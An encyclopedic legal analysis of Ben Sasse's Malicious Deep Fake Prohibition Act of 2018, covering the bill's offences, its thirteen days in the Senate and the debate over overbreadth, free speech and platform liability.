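# The Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018

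## What the bill said and what became of it

The Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018, a U.S. Senate bill, would have made it a federal crime to create or distribute a deepfake to facilitate another crime or civil wrong. Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it as S. 3805 on 21 December 2018. It expired thirteen days later without a hearing, a vote or a cosponsor. People still cite it because commentators generally describe it as the first federal bill aimed at deepfakes. The news site Axios, in *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019), called it "the first of its kind", which is roughly right, although Sasse had mentioned deepfakes in an earlier bill.

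A deepfake is a realistic fake video, recording or image of a real person, usually made with AI. The word was about a year old when Sasse used it in his bill. The law professor Rebecca Delfino, in *Pornographic Deepfakes* (2019), traces it to late 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called "Deepfakes" uploaded pornographic videos with celebrities' faces laid over those of the performers. Another anonymous user then released FakeApp, a free program that let people with no programming experience do the same. Until then, making convincing doctored video had been slow and expensive work for film studios. Most deepfakes in 2018 were pornography of this sort, but the Sasse bill doesn't mention sexual images. It covers fraud and other wrongdoing in general.

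The bill relies on the concept of a tort and on Section 230. A tort is a civil wrong, such as defamation or nuisance, for which the injured person can sue but which is not in itself a crime. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from most liability for what their users post, but not from federal criminal law. Prosecutors could therefore use a new federal crime against a platform that hosts or spreads a user's post, where a lawsuit over the same post would usually fail.

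### The text of section 1041

The bill was four printed pages long, and nearly all of it was a proposed section 1041 of title 18 of the US Code, the title that contains most federal crimes. The section was headed "Fraud in connection with audiovisual records".

The bill begins by defining a "deep fake", which it spells as two words, as an audiovisual record that someone has created or altered so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record" of what an individual actually said or did. An audiovisual record is any audio or visual media in electronic form, including photographs and sound recordings. The definitions don't mention artificial intelligence or any other technique, so they cover a FakeApp video, a photograph retouched by hand, and a speech re-cut so that the speaker seems to have said the opposite. Read literally, they also cover a mimic's recorded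 phone message.

The test is whether a fake would deceive a reasonable observer, regardless of whether it deceived the people who saw or heard it. A polished forgery therefore meets the definition even if nobody believes it, while a clumsy one does not, even if it fools a distracted clerk. Consent is also irrelevant, so a synthetic version of an actor's voice is a "deep fake" even if she agreed to it. The definition alone makes nothing illegal. The offences add a requirement of intent, which distinguishes a swindler's use of deep fakes from a film studio's.

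The bill sets out two offences. Both require the use of some "means or facility of interstate or foreign commerce", a requirement that almost anything sent by telephone or over the internet meets.

- **Creation.** A person commits this offence by making a "deep fake" with the intent to distribute it, and with the further intent that distributing it would "facilitate criminal or tortious conduct" under federal, state, local or tribal law.
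- **Distribution.** A person commits this offence by distributing an audiovisual record with actual knowledge that it is a "deep fake", and with the same intent to facilitate a crime or tort.

Under the bill's facilitation clause, both offences require intent to facilitate a crime or tort, but the crime or tort need not happen. The creation offence is complete once someone has made a fake intending to distribute it and thereby facilitate a crime or tort, even if they never share it. Because the clause covers torts, it would also have made people liable to prison for facilitating some wrongs for which the victim could otherwise only sue. Much of the later objection to the wording starts from this point.

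Under the bill, a distributor would be guilty only if they had actual knowledge that a clip was a deepfake and also intended its distribution to facilitate a crime or tort. Actual knowledge means knowing a fact, not just having reason to suspect it. Someone who knowingly posted a fake clip to warn people or for a laugh, without that intent, would commit no offence. Axios reported that the bill would catch distributors such as Facebook "only if they know" that they are distributing a deepfake, and Delfino summarised it in much the same way. Both left out the intent requirement, which the text joins to knowledge with an "and".

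The basic maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if creating, reproducing or distributing the fake "could be reasonably expected to" facilitate violence or affect a government proceeding. The proceeding may be administrative, legislative or judicial, at any level of government, and the bill expressly includes running elections and conducting foreign relations.

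To be guilty at all, a defendant must have intended some crime or tort, but need not have intended, or even thought about, the consequence that multiplies the maximum sentence by five. It is enough that a reasonable person could have expected it. Axios and Delfino both wrote that the higher tier applied to fakes that could "disrupt" government or an election, but the bill's word is "affect", which is a much easier standard to meet.

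The section ends with two limits on liability. The first protects providers of an "interactive computer service", a term from Section 230 that covers platforms. A provider is not liable for voluntarily restricting access to "deep fakes" in good faith, or for giving other people the technical means to restrict it. This clause does not protect a platform that leaves a video up, which has to rely on the elements of the offence instead. The second limit rules out liability for any activity that the First Amendment protects. Since no statute can validly punish such activity, the clause arguably does little more than encourage judges to read the rest narrowly.

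### A forged order from the director

To see how the elements fit together, suppose a fraudster uses recordings of a company director's speeches to generate a voice message in which the director seems to demand an urgent payment. An accomplice emails the file to the finance department, and a clerk has the bank send the money. Weeks later the recording leaks, and a stranger who thinks it is real posts it on a social network as an example of how rich people talk to their staff.

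The maker is guilty of the creation offence. A sound recording is an audiovisual record, and this one would seem authentic to a reasonable listener. The maker intended that the accomplice would send it and that sending it would bring about a fraud. The email supplies the link to interstate commerce. The maker would still be guilty if the police had arrived before the accomplice sent the recording, provided that the maker had already used the internet or something similar.

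The bill does not define "distribute", so a defence lawyer might argue that emailing one file to one office is not distribution, though in ordinary English it probably is. If the fraudster had instead spoken to the clerk live through voice-changing software, a court would have had to decide whether an unrecorded call is a "record".

The distribution offence requires actual knowledge as well as intent, so an accomplice who sent the file to get the money would be guilty if they knew the voice was synthetic. The offence would not cover an accomplice who knew about the fraud but believed the recording was genuine, perhaps an old message that the fraudster was passing off as new, though ordinary fraud law might still apply.

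The stranger has neither the knowledge nor the intent and is in no danger under the bill, however careless the repost was.

The platform's liability is harder to judge. Before anyone complains, it has no actual knowledge that the recording is fake. Once the director's lawyers have sent proof, it may well know. Section 230 would not protect it then, because the charge is a federal crime. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company intended its hosting to facilitate a crime or tort, and the bank fraud ended weeks ago. A defamation theory comes closer, because the clip makes the director look like a bully and the platform is keeping it up despite now knowing it is false. The bill leaves the courts to decide whether knowingly leaving something up amounts to intending the harm, so a cautious platform might remove the clip rather than risk prosecution.

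On these facts the maker and the accomplice face at most two years in prison. If the company were in the middle of a merger review, however, the fraudster might make the message sound urgent by having the director mention that the figures sent to the regulator were false. A jury could find that such a recording might reasonably be expected to affect an administrative proceeding. The maximum would then be ten years, even though the fraudster cared only about the money.

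### Thirteen days in the Senate

GovInfo, the federal government's online repository of official documents, lists two actions on the bill, both dated 21 December 2018: Sasse introduced it, and the Senate read it twice and referred it to the Judiciary Committee. A government shutdown began the next day. The bill had no cosponsors. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, gives the outcome as "died in committee".

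The bill lapsed when the 115th Congress ended on 3 January 2019. (Axios and Delfino both put its expiry at the end of 2018, which is a few days early.) Any bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapses without a vote, and a sponsor who still wants it must reintroduce it under a new number in the next Congress. With Christmas and a shutdown in between, hardly any bill introduced so late could have got a hearing, so its failure is very weak evidence of what other senators thought of it. The timing looks more like an attempt to have a text ready for discussion the following year, and in January 2019 Sasse's office told Axios that he intended to reintroduce the bill.

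Sasse seems never to have reintroduced the criminal bill. On 7 May 2019, in the next Congress, he introduced *S. 1348* (2019), a U.S. Senate bill to make the Secretary of Defense study the "cyberexploitation" of members of the armed forces and their families. It had three cosponsors, while the criminal bill had none. The text on Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking site, includes "deep fakes" among the things to assess and asks for policy recommendations, but it creates no offence. In *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (2020), the security company Malwarebytes found at least four federal deepfake bills then before Congress, including Sasse's study bill but not the criminal bill.

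The Senate adopted the study as an amendment by voice vote on 2 July 2020, according to Bill Sponsor. A later text of the provision in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, adds an intelligence assessment of how foreign governments and others might use "machine-manipulated media" of service members in information warfare. Sasse also kept some interest in the private harms. An archived Congress.gov page, *Senator Ben Sasse*, lists him as the only cosponsor of a December 2020 bill by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, to stop people uploading pornographic images to platforms without the consent of those shown.

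The only evidence that the criminal bill was not reintroduced in 2021 or 2022 is that no second version from those years has been found. Sasse could no longer reintroduce it after he resigned from the Senate on 8 January 2023, the date given in Ballotpedia's *Ben Sasse*.

### Whether it was the first

The Sasse bill was probably the first in Congress to propose criminal penalties specifically for deepfakes. Another federal proposal had already mentioned them, and an earlier bill had taken a different approach to a related subject.

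That earlier bill was the ENOUGH Act (the Ending Nonconsensual Online User Graphic Harassment Act), which Senator Kamala Harris introduced on 28 November 2017, according to ProPublica's *S.2162* page, at about the time the first face-swap videos were appearing on Reddit. It provided up to five years in prison for knowingly distributing intimate images of an identifiable person who had not consented. Its wording excluded face-swap victims, more firmly in the introduced version than in an earlier draft. That draft, the U.S. Senate's *Ending Nonconsensual Online User Graphic Harassment Act of 2017* (2017), covered images "in original or modified format" and excluded simulated sexual acts, but arguably not faked nudes. The introduced version, as Delfino quotes it, required that neither the sexual conduct nor the nudity be simulated. Both versions also required a reasonable expectation that the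 image would stay private, which is hard to apply to a scene that never took place. The bill lapsed on the same day as Sasse's.

The term "deep fake" reached the House of Representatives in July 2018, when Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat, and Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, proposed an amendment to that year's intelligence bill. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 6237* (2018) lists the amendment. Its text, the committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115–80* (2018), would have required the Director of National Intelligence to report within 180 days on the threat from "deep fake technology", meaning "hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio", but it would not have created a crime.

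The Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may debate, did not let the amendment through. Murphy later alleged, in The Hill's *Lawmaker alleges political payback in failed 'deepfakes' measure*, that the committee's chairman, Pete Sessions, had blocked it out of loyalty to a friend she had beaten in the 2016 election. Sessions denied this, saying that he did not remember the amendment and that members had to come to the committee and work for their proposals.

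Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 3788* page lists Sasse as the sponsor of an earlier bill directing several federal departments to study the cyberexploitation of their employees. The bill's text, also on Bill Sponsor, includes a request for an assessment of "deep fakes". The Senate numbers its bills in order of introduction, so S. 3788 came before S. 3805. The gap was short, because Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 3786* page dates that bill to 19 December 2018, two days before Sasse proposed his new crime.

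## Whether a new federal crime was needed

In *This new technology could send American politics into a tailspin*, published in the Washington Post two months before he introduced the bill, Sasse (2018) asked readers to imagine finding a newly unearthed video on a news site they trusted in the autumn of 2020. The video shows Donald Trump, as a candidate in 2016, and Vladimir Putin laughing over a US electoral map as they seem to discuss how to swing the election. The picture is perfectly sharp, and reporters struggle to establish where Trump was that day. Sasse then described a recording of Hillary Clinton and Attorney General Loretta Lynch plotting to derail the FBI's investigation of Clinton's private email server. Both are fakes, and supporters of each party might want to believe one of them.

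Sasse wrote that US intelligence leaders feared a deepfakes "perfect storm", a phrase he got from a senior official. He described three parts to it. First, the technology was powerful, cheap and fairly simple to use. Second, hostile states could use it. Putin had a lot to gain from weakening American support for NATO, and China would eventually be "incredibly good at this". Third, the public was so divided that foreigners could exploit its quarrels, and Sasse blamed this for most of the country's unreadiness. In a speech on 31 October, he said the share of Americans who thought of the other party as evil had risen from 14% to 41% in a quarter of a century (National Press Club, 2018).

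By 30 November he was predicting wider damage, telling a security conference in Texas that deepfakes would destroy lives, upset financial markets and perhaps start wars, according to The Washington Times (2018). If a fake showed a world leader ordering an attack, he said, people who still had some public trust would have to appear on camera together and say it wasn't real.

Sasse's Post article calls for stronger cyber offence and defence, a modernised government, and citizens who give their political opponents the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't argue for a new crime. It ends by saying that national recovery "won't come from Washington". He introduced the bill nine weeks later. He seems to have come closest to explaining it in January 2019, when he told Axios that deepfakes kept the intelligence community up at night and yet "Washington isn't really discussing the problem". A short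 bill with an alarming title is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but it doesn't show that the criminal law was missing anything. The argument that it was comes from legal scholars.

### What prison adds to a lawsuit

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) point out in *Deep Fakes* that prison is a threat even to someone with no money, who has little to fear from a lawsuit. Police can also trace people whom a private victim could never find, and governments can ask for extradition. Delfino adds that suing is expensive and that plaintiffs have to use their own names, which a victim of faked pornography may not be able to face.

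There is a little evidence that the threat of prison deters image-based sexual abuse. The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other and laws aren't keeping up* (2025) cites a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. People who had committed such abuse named jail as one of the strongest deterrents. But the survey only shows what they thought would have stopped them, which is weaker evidence than proof that jail would have done so.

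Chesney and Citron themselves wrote that criminal liability could close the gaps left by lawsuits, but "only to a limited extent." State and local police often failed to pursue cyberstalking complaints because officers had no training in the relevant laws or in tracing abusers online. Federal prosecutors had a much better record but couldn't take on large numbers of cases. Chesney and Citron expected only the most extreme deepfakes to get attention.

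In any case, these are advantages of criminal law in general. They support a new offence only if prosecutors had no suitable charge to bring already. Delfino went through the federal statutes and concluded that, for faked pornography, prosecutors often didn't:

- **Threats.** Section 875(c) of title 18 punishes threats to kidnap or injure someone. A fake sex video can injure its victim without threatening anything.
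- **Hacking.** Section 1030 helps if the culprit broke into the victim's computer or email to get the pictures. It is no use if the face came from a public social media page.
- **Stalking.** Delfino reads section 2261A as requiring that the victim fear death or serious injury. That seems too narrow, since Chesney and Citron quote another part of the section under which conduct likely to cause "substantial emotional distress" is enough. The online offence does require a course of conduct, however, so a single upload may not qualify even if millions of people watch it.

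Prosecutors could sometimes work around such gaps by charging a related offence. Delfino's example is Kevin Bollaert, who ran a website for intimate pictures posted without consent and a second site that charged the victims $250 to $350 to have them removed. A California court convicted him of identity theft and extortion and sentenced him to eighteen years. Delfino objects that Bollaert was not convicted of posting the pictures. If he had not asked for money, prosecutors could not have charged him with extortion.

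She did not think the Sasse bill would help, because its facilitation clause depended on a second offence, which people who post faked pornography rarely have in mind. She also thought Sasse had written it with political fakes in mind, and the Post article supports this. The bill would therefore have addressed the best-documented gap in federal law only incidentally, if at all.

### The duplication objection

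In February 2018, before Sasse wrote his bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed any new deepfake law, arguing that anyone harmed by a deepfake could already find a remedy. If the maker demands money to suppress a video, that is extortion, and if the maker uses it to torment someone, harassment laws apply.

EFF looked to civil law for most other cases. It thought the best fit was "false light", a claim against someone who publishes a highly offensive false impression of the plaintiff. Courts have long applied it to doctored photographs. Defamation covers damage to reputation, and a separate tort covers deliberately causing severe emotional distress. People can also sue when someone profits from their image without permission, and the copyright owner of a photograph or film may have a claim if a deepfake reuses it.

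It's a good list, but most of it is lawsuits, with all the drawbacks that Chesney, Citron and Delfino describe. About a third of states don't recognise false light. If the subject is of public interest, the plaintiff must also prove that the publisher meant the audience to believe the fake.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Should Congress Pass A "Deep Fakes" Law?* (2019), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the Sasse bill mostly added "a federal criminal law hammer" to conduct that could already lead to prison or a lawsuit. Federal law and its state equivalents also already punish people who help someone else commit a crime. Slate's *Congress Wants to Solve Deepfakes by 2020* (2019) similarly argued that the bill would do nothing to reduce the risk and "just toughens the punishment".

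Existing law already covered fraud committed with deepfakes. FIRE, a free-speech group, gives the example of a finance worker in Hong Kong who transferred $25 million to scammers who had impersonated the company's chief financial officer on a video call. A prosecutor doesn't need a deepfake statute to charge a scheme like that, because fraud law applies regardless of how the lie is told.

The objection is weaker in two places. The law on helping a criminal generally applies only once somebody has committed the crime, but a person could be guilty under the Sasse bill as soon as they had made a fake with the necessary intent. The law of attempt and conspiracy covers some of these cases, but not all. Making a federal crime of conduct that was only a tort is also a large change, even though the conduct was already unlawful. The FBI could investigate a defamation that the victim couldn't afford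 to sue over, and Section 230 would no longer protect a platform. Kerr recognized this too, and thought the bill went much too far in covering torts.

Apart from catching people earlier, though, the bill would not have made anything newly unlawful. It relied on existing law to define the underlying wrongs, so it had the same gaps. A prosecutor could probably have used the Sasse bill against most faked pornography if EFF was right that false light covers it. But if Delfino was right that existing law often failed victims, the bill would have failed many of them too.

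### The argument since then

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, rejects the claim that existing law is enough. If it were, she argues, deepfake abuse would not have grown so sharply without a matching rise in criminal charges. She made the argument to Arthur Holland Michel for a 2024 WIRED article on the American Civil Liberties Union's resistance to new deepfake laws, which eDiscovery Today's *Constitutional Right to Make Deepfakes* (2024) summarises.

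She gave no figures for either the abuse or the charges. Even if she is right about both, charges could be scarce because no law fitted the conduct, or because police had usable laws and didn't use them, as Chesney and Citron argued. If Chesney and Citron are right, a new statute would help only if it changed what the police do. It might, since an officer can recognise an offence with "deepfake" in its name more easily than a clause of the stalking law.

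The two sides differed little on sexual images. Even Slate wanted lawmakers to make sure that revenge-porn laws covered deepfakes. By the end of 2025, all fifty states had such laws and Congress had passed one, but Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026) still described the legal status of AI-made images as unclear.

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the fullest recent defence of existing law in *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026). She points out that almost every state lets people sue over unauthorised use of their name, face or voice, that no state has rejected such a right for the living, and that these laws apply whatever technology the defendant used. Some of the laws are more than a century old. In 2025 a federal court in New York allowed a claim over cloned voices to go ahead under the state's privacy statute. But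 that statute applies only to advertising and trade, so it may not cover a fake that someone posts out of spite.

Rothman went further in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. The journalist Julia Angwin was suing Grammarly, a writing-software company, for offering to edit text in the style of named writers who had not agreed to it. Angwin had argued in the New York Times that the episode showed the need for the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas. Rothman replied that Angwin already had a strong case under existing law and that the Act might not cover it. Rothman also called for "a high bar" for new legislation, arguing that it can leave people worse off by displacing better state laws.

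Rothman's argument is persuasive about companies, since Angwin knew whom to sue and Grammarly could pay. The criminal law is for defendants who are anonymous or penniless, and Rothman's examples don't show that civil claims work against them. She does concede one gap in most of these laws, which allow a fake that deceives the public as long as the person with the rights to the image approved it. The Sasse bill would have counted such a fake as a "deep fake", since its definition ignores consent, but a prosecutor would still have had to link it to a crime or tort.

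### The Trump–Putin video under the bill

Sasse's own example is a fair test of whether his bill covered the harms he feared. The video is clearly a "deep fake", so a prosecutor would mainly need to identify the crime or tort that its maker meant to facilitate. Deceiving voters would not qualify, because it is not generally a crime, and Chesney and Citron note that courts have struck down attempts to ban election lies. Setting Americans against each other is not a crime either.

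That leaves defamation, or perhaps false light. FIRE accepts that a person shown in a deceptive deepfake could sue for either if it damaged their reputation. As a public figure, Trump would have to prove that the maker knew the video was false or didn't care whether it was, which is easy enough when the maker invented it. A defence lawyer would reply that the bill requires a distribution that "would facilitate" a tort, and that posting this video is the tort itself rather than a step that facilitates it. A court might find that argument too clever, but judges are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

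Even a successful prosecution would rest on the harm to Trump's reputation, while Sasse worried about the harm to everyone else. A fake that made a candidate look braver or kinder than he was could mislead just as many voters, but it would be much harder to find anyone it had wronged.

The ten-year maximum is also hard to apply here. The U.S. Senate text refers to "the administration of an election", which in ordinary English means registering voters, running polling stations and counting the votes. A fake of an official announcing the wrong polling day would clearly affect that, but a video that changes people's minds about a candidate would not, at least on the natural reading. A 2020 House bill addressed such videos much more directly. According to LegiScan's *US HB6088* page, it covered deceptive media meant to trick a voter into voting for or against a candidate. Sasse's prosecutor might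 still be able to seek ten years on other grounds, because the higher penalty also applies to fakes that could affect foreign relations, and this one shows the man who is now president conspiring with Putin.

All of this assumes that someone can be put on trial. Sasse expected such videos to come from hostile governments, and Chesney and Citron thought that a US prosecution "will mean little" to foreign agents who are unlikely to be in US custody. It might worry private individuals who sometimes work for those governments, if they want to travel. Identifying the maker would also be hard. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that it would be a constant challenge to work out whether a deepfake came from an intelligence service or a single troll, and that the damage is largely done once people have watched it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019).

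The bill would not make criminals of Americans who shared the video because they believed it, so prosecutors could reach only accomplices in the United States who knew it was fake. If the video appeared in the last days of a campaign, any charges against them would almost certainly come after the vote, while the trusted people Sasse wanted to speak on camera could do so the same evening.

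## Whether the offence was drawn too widely

Critics of Sasse's bill complained most often that it covered too much, even though it fitted his own example badly. Orin Kerr made the fullest case in his Volokh Conspiracy post. He accepted that Congress might reasonably want to punish an act that makes an existing wrong worse. But how much a law against helping any crime or tort covers depends on how many crimes and torts there are, and American law has a vast number of petty ones. Legislators who write such a law are thinking of a few serious wrongs, such as fraud, but prosecutors can use it for all the others, including wrongs that have nothing to do with the harm Congress had in mind.

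### The hacking cases

Kerr's evidence came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A first offence of accessing a computer without authorisation is generally a misdemeanour under that Act, but it becomes a felony if the intruder acted "in furtherance of any criminal or tortious act" under federal or state law. Kerr thought prosecutors had been "very creative" in finding such acts, and gave three examples.

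Lori Drew helped run a fake MySpace profile that deceived a thirteen-year-old girl, who later killed herself. Prosecutors argued that breaking MySpace's terms of service was unauthorised access, and that it was a felony because Drew meant to further the tort of intentionally inflicting emotional distress. In 2008 the jury rejected the felony charges and convicted her of misdemeanours. The judge threw out the misdemeanour convictions the following year.

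Andrew Auernheimer faced charges over the collection of iPad users' email addresses through a security flaw in AT&T's website. The government's felony theory was that his unauthorised access under federal law furthered unauthorised access under New Jersey law, which comes close to saying that an offence furthered itself. He received a 41-month sentence. An appeal court vacated the conviction in 2014 because New Jersey was the wrong place to try him, as FindLaw's *US v. Auernheimer* (2014) explains. The court therefore didn't have to rule on the felony theory. It remarked in a footnote that the government had failed to prove unauthorised access under the New Jersey law, according to the law firm Seyfarth in *Third Circuit Signals Pro-Defendant Interpretation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2014).

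Elaine Cioni harassed a former romantic partner and broke into email accounts. Prosecutors charged her with opening one victim's account, then used the same intrusion as the further crime that made the offence a felony. In *United States v. Cioni* (2011), the Fourth Circuit held that prosecutors had wrongly raised two of her convictions to felonies, and it sent the case back for misdemeanour convictions. The judges reasoned, in a passage Kerr quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy at the time, that counting the same conduct twice created a "merger problem" close to double jeopardy.

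Kerr was one of Auernheimer's lawyers, and his name is on the cover of the appeal brief by Ekeland, Jaffe and colleagues (2013), *Appellant's Amended Reply Brief*, so he was not a neutral observer. But the charges are a matter of record, and they show prosecutors using the provision in ways that Congress probably never imagined.

Still, none of the three defendants ended up with a felony conviction based on such a theory, although Auernheimer won on a different point. A defender of the Sasse bill could fairly say that judges and juries can be trusted to stop such prosecutions. But two of these took an appeal to stop, and a defendant facing ten years may prefer to plead guilty to something rather than wait.

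The comparison is too favourable to Sasse's bill in one respect, because the hacking law's provision only raises the penalty for conduct that is already a crime. Making a deepfake is usually lawful, so the bill's required link to another crime or tort would have been the main thing separating a joke from a felony. But much of the trouble in Drew's case came from the vague idea of "unauthorised" access, which has no equivalent in the bill.

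### A loud party and a thrown phone

In the first of Kerr's two invented examples, Sally puts her own face on footage of President Trump at a rally. The result is so convincing and funny that she throws a party to hand out copies. She books a live band that is loud enough to be a private nuisance, a tort against her neighbours. Kerr thought this might be a federal felony, since Sally would be knowingly distributing a deepfake and the giveaway would be the reason people came.

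Sally's conduct more or less fits most elements of the offence. It makes no difference that the fake shows Sally herself. A reasonable observer would know that she isn't the president, but might believe that she had once spoken at a rally. Kerr's quotation from the bill leaves out the interstate-commerce requirement in the U.S. Senate text. Handing a disc to a guest may not meet that requirement, but downloading the footage or emailing the file probably would.

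The difficulty is that Sally must intend the distribution of the video to facilitate tortious conduct. The tortious conduct here is the noise, and guests don't make a band louder. A prosecutor could say that there would have been no band without guests and no guests without the video, but on that view a person "facilitates" anything they give someone else a reason to do. It is also unclear whether Sally would have to know the noise was unlawful or only intend the noise. Kerr's "might" is fair, but a court would have to choose the wider reading at almost every step to convict her.

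In the second example, Bob has an old phone that he knows contains a deepfake. He gets angry at his neighbour Carl and throws the phone at him. Kerr asked whether Bob had distributed a deepfake to further the tort of battery, and whether he might face the ten-year maximum because the distribution "facilitates violence".

A man who throws a phone containing a deep fake at someone almost certainly would not commit the bill's offence. The bill requires an intent that distributing the record would facilitate the tort, and the phone would cause the same injury if the record were deleted. Even if throwing the phone counts as distribution, the throw is also the battery, so a prosecutor would be relying on the same act for both, much as in Cioni's case. That ruling concerned a different statute, but a judge would probably find its reasoning attractive.

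Kerr answered the question "maybe, maybe not", and argued that the bill must be overbroad if anyone could even ask it. This is not very convincing, because a law professor can raise a far-fetched question about most statutes.

A more ordinary example would have served him better. Suppose a student fakes a voice message in which the head teacher tells the night guard to let some of the student's friends into the gym, and emails it to the guard so that they can play basketball there without permission. The friends are trespassing, which is a tort even if they do no damage, and the student made the recording to bring that about. The bill covers this on an ordinary reading, so the student faces up to two years in federal prison for something that most schools would deal with themselves.

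Kerr was therefore right that the bill covered trivial wrongs, but his suggestion that it covered wrongs with no real connection to the fake is less convincing.

### Parody and other false speech

David Greene, the civil liberties director of EFF, told Axios that a federal crime of making malicious deepfakes might hamper protected speech, such as parody videos. In *Deepfakes and the Weaponization of Disinformation*, Brown (2020) likewise called the rush to regulate "frightening", because parody and entertainment have strong First Amendment protection.

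Some kinds of fake other than parody also have some protection. The leading case on false statements is United States v. Alvarez, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the federal statute that made this lie a crime. No opinion had a majority, but four justices wrote that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false.

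The government can still punish many lies. Langa (2021) explains in *Deepfakes, Real Consequences* that it may restrict false statements intended to cause a legally recognised harm, if the restriction actually helps to prevent that harm. The justices' examples included perjury and impersonating an official.

On this test the Sasse bill looks much safer than the law struck down in Alvarez. Its facilitation clause ties each offence to a crime or tort, and most crimes and torts involve a harm that the law recognises. Spivak (2019), a law review article, concluded that no regulation of the technology was constitutionally permissible, but that is hard to accept for a bill whose most obvious target is fraud.

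A court can strike down a law for overbreadth if the law punishes a substantial amount of protected speech along with the conduct it may lawfully punish. The court can strike it down for everybody, even if the defendant who objects could have been convicted under a narrower law. Langa's example is a Virginia statute on cross burning. The Supreme Court rejected the part that treated any burning as evidence of an intent to intimidate, because people sometimes burn crosses for other reasons. The Sasse bill contains no such provision, so prosecutors would have had to prove intent each time.

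Kerr used "overbroad" more loosely, to mean that the bill covered too much conduct of any kind. Trespassing in a gym isn't protected speech, so his objection could be right without making the bill unconstitutional. But an offence that covers too much conduct can also be used to punish speech. In Auernheimer's case, Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic argued in a supporting brief that the government had escalated the charge because he allegedly gave information to a news website, and so was punishing him for speech. Sally would have a similar complaint, because her neighbours object to the noise but she would go to prison for the joke.

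One of the bill's safeguards for parody is the reasonable-observer test, which excludes anything obviously fake. This protects crude parody better than realistic parody. In 2019 the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe made a video in which Mark Zuckerberg seems to boast about one man's "total control of billions of people's stolen data", as part of an art installation about how technology companies influence voters. The face is lifelike but the words are absurd, and the bill doesn't specify which should decide whether the test is met. The test depends only on how the record would appear, so it is also unclear whether a caption beside the video would help.

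The intent requirement protects the artists better. They wanted to criticise the data business, and unless the video was itself tortious, there was no crime or tort for them to facilitate. Because the bill relied on existing torts, it would also have adopted tort law's free-speech limits. In 1988, for example, the Supreme Court refused to let a public figure collect damages for a magazine parody that nobody could have taken as fact. That ruling gives less protection to someone whose parody looks real. Whether a satirist may use a celebrity's likeness or a studio's footage is even harder to determine, because it can depend on state publicity rights and copyright's fair-use rules.

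The last safeguard is the clause exempting any activity that the First Amendment protects. Delfino, whose worry was the opposite of Greene's, thought the clause was so broad that the maker of nearly any deepfake could claim a parody or satire defence. A swindler could call a forged voice message satire, but would gain nothing by it, because the clause protects only what the Constitution already protects.

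For the same reason, the clause is not much use to an honest speaker. Suppose a comedian wants to know whether she can safely post a realistic video of a senator. Under the clause, she can if a court would later find the video protected. She has to predict that ruling on questions that divide judges, and if she gets it wrong she may face a criminal trial. Some people in her position won't post the video, even though they would have won in court. An express exception for satire and parody, like the one in California's 2019 law on election deepfakes, would leave her with less to guess.

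### What a platform had to know

Sasse's bill would have exposed platforms to prosecution because its offence was a federal crime, and Section 230 doesn't block federal prosecutions. Section 230 does block many state prosecutions, which Delfino gives as a reason for dealing with deepfakes in federal law. According to Langa, a Massachusetts bill of 2019 put a definition and facilitation clause almost identical to Sasse's into the state's law on identity fraud. A platform could probably have used Section 230 against that offence, but not against Sasse's.

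The law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, who usually agree about online abuse, criticised the bill's treatment of distributors for opposite reasons. Citron told Axios that it made them liable too broadly. She expected platforms, fearing liability, to take down everything reported as a deepfake, including legitimate posts. Franks thought that proving a distributor's actual knowledge could be nearly impossible.

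Citron and Franks disagree, in effect, about whether a complaint gives a platform actual knowledge. If it does, Citron is right to expect mass deletions. If it is only an allegation, which the platform may disbelieve or never properly read, Franks is right that prosecutors will struggle. The bill doesn't specify, so both could be right about different companies. A large, cautious platform would delete the clip, while a site that depends on abusive videos would claim not to know they were fake. The bill's good-faith clause would also have encouraged deletion, since it gave no protection to platforms that left a video up.

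The bill also required intent, which the argument so far leaves out, as did the summaries in Axios and in Delfino's article. Axios didn't report whether Citron had taken this requirement into account. It would have narrowed the offence considerably. When Facebook refused to remove the fake Zuckerberg video in 2019, a prosecutor could easily have proved that the company knew it was fake. But the prosecutor would have had nothing to charge, because leaving up an artwork that mocked the company's chief executive was not an attempt to help anyone commit a tort.

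Citron's worry is partly justified. Lawyers sometimes use "intent" to cover results a person knows are practically certain, as well as results they want. On that reading, a platform like the one hosting the company director's forged message could be liable once it had seen the proof. But the platform would need to know about the wrong as well as the fakery, and it wouldn't learn about the wrong from a bare report that a video is a deepfake. Citron's prediction that platforms would take down *everything* reported therefore seems too strong.

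The intent requirement strengthens Franks's objection. If actual knowledge is hard to prove, proving both knowledge and intent is harder. The bill was probably more likely to be useless than oppressive, at least against platforms.

### Narrower drafts

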